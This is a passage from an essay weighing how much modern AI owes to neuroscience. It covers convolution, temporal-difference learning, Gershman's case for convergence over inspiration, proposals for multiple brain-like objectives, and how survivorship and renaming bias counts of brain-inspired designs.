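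Convolution is the strongest example on Hassabis's side, and Gershman checked it against the original recordings. Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper reported cells that responded to patches of the visual field ranging from about 4 to 10 degrees across and differing in shape. Some cells responded to one eye and some to both. In 1974 they reported that the patches grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Weight sharing, which made the networks practical, treats every detector in a layer as a shifted copy of the others, and this contradicted the data from the beginning.

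This affects how much credit the biology deserves, since most of the gain in LeCun's 1989 comparison came from sharing weights. But Fukushima's exact copies simplified a pattern that Hubel and Wiesel had found. Without the recordings, an engineer could have reached the idea by reasoning that an object looks the same wherever it appears, and the mathematics would have been easier. Gershman is right that the data alone did not contain the principle, but the biology supplied a reason to try it in 1980 and a working example of layers that build complex features from simple ones.

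Gershman argues that if animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration for the temporal-difference algorithm, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. Sutton and Barto published a model of animal conditioning that year and another in 1990, using largely the same experiments, but only the later one used the algorithm, which Sutton had worked out in the meantime. The intervening years went to slow work on defining the problem that a learner has to solve, and the solution then improved the models of animals.

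One objection is that the 1981 model already contained part of the algorithm. It changed the strength of a cue according to the difference between two successive outputs, but it lacked the discounted estimate of future reward that gave the algorithm its general form. The record fits mutual influence between the two projects better than influence in one direction. Researchers later matched the algorithm to dopamine neurons, and that influence did run from computer science to neuroscience.

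Gershman argues more broadly that the theories biologists need to interpret their recordings have usually come from outside biology. Information theory, which came from engineering, led to models of how the senses compress their input. Fourier analysis, a method for breaking a signal into waves, shaped models of vision, and physics supplied models of how networks store memories. Gershman therefore prefers convergence to inspiration, and would use neuroscience to check algorithms that engineers already have.

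This check has its own weakness, since the most accurate image networks are no longer the most brain-like. Gershman anticipates part of the problem and warns against reducing the brain to one number for engineers to maximise. The check may still help in choosing between two equally good algorithms, and it may help more with goals such as saving energy, where brains clearly do better than present machines.

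Other sources credit neuroscience with an earlier contribution. A 2024 essay in The Transmitter credits neuroscientists, among them Donald Hebb, with the idea that learning happens at the synapse, and calls this idea central to modern networks. In *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, speakers also trace machine learning to the architecture of the brain, from the perceptron onwards. The historical claim is sound, because the people who built the first networks were thinking about neurons. But adjusting numbers until a formula fits the data is much older than Hebb's work. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805. Neuroscience gave engineers a reason to arrange many adjustable numbers as a network of simple units. No ablation can test that contribution,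 because removing the adjustable weights leaves nothing that learns.

The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and holds an appointment at Stanford University. It presents the two fields as having a common origin and divergent paths, and suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. This position is compatible with both Hassabis's account of the beginnings and Gershman's account of the exchange between the fields since then. The forecast that the brain may prove useful to engineers is hard to test because it has no date.

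In 2016 Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording suggested that different parts of the brain optimise different goals, which change as the brain develops. Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argued in a late 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI researchers have paid too little attention to this. Most networks train on one simple objective, such as predicting the next word. Evolution may have built many specific objectives into the brain, so that an infant finds faces interesting or feels shame at the right moment, and these may explain how people learn so much from so little.

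The Transmitter lists a related proposal, that engineers could make AI safer by copying the way a small set of wants, such as hunger, keeps control of a much larger cognitive system. Engineers could test both ideas by training three networks of the same size on the same data. The first would have a single objective, the second would have several objectives taken from research on infants, and the third would have the same number of objectives as the second, chosen without reference to infants. If the second network beat the first but not the third, the gain would come from having several objectives, not from the infant research. Without the third network, engineers couldn't separate these two explanations, just as researchers couldn't tell whether the order of examples explained the gains from curriculum learning until someone tried random order.

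### Survivorship and renaming

Two biases affect any count of how many successful designs came from the study of the mind. The first is survivorship bias, which arises when people examine only the ideas that succeeded. The second is renaming, which happened to the designs with the verdict "Named afterwards", such as HARPY and experience replay.

An invented example shows how strongly they can distort a count. Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas, 100 from the study of the mind and 900 from engineering, and 5% of each kind succeed, so borrowing from the study of the mind makes success neither more nor less likely. Of the 50 successes, 5 are borrowed ideas, or 10%. If later writers find a parallel in the brain for a third of the 45 engineering successes, history books will list 20 of the 50 successes, or 40%, as inspired by the mind or brain. A reader who sees that list but none of the 950 failures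 will reasonably conclude that brains are an excellent source of designs.

Forgotten origins bias the count downward. If two of the five borrowed ideas have become so ordinary that nobody mentions where they came from, a citation count will find three out of 50, or 6%. The same history can therefore yield 40% when counted from retrospective reviews and 6% when counted from reference lists. People who see neuroscience everywhere in AI and people who see it almost nowhere disagree partly because they rely on these different records.

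Reading the original papers and the inventors' own accounts can correct for renaming and forgetting, at least when the inventors recall accurately, but not for survivorship, because most failed ideas left no paper. Correcting for survivorship requires listing the ideas and their sources before the results are known. The BabyLM organisers came close by naming one approach in advance and publishing the losing entries too. Few other areas of AI have kept such a record.
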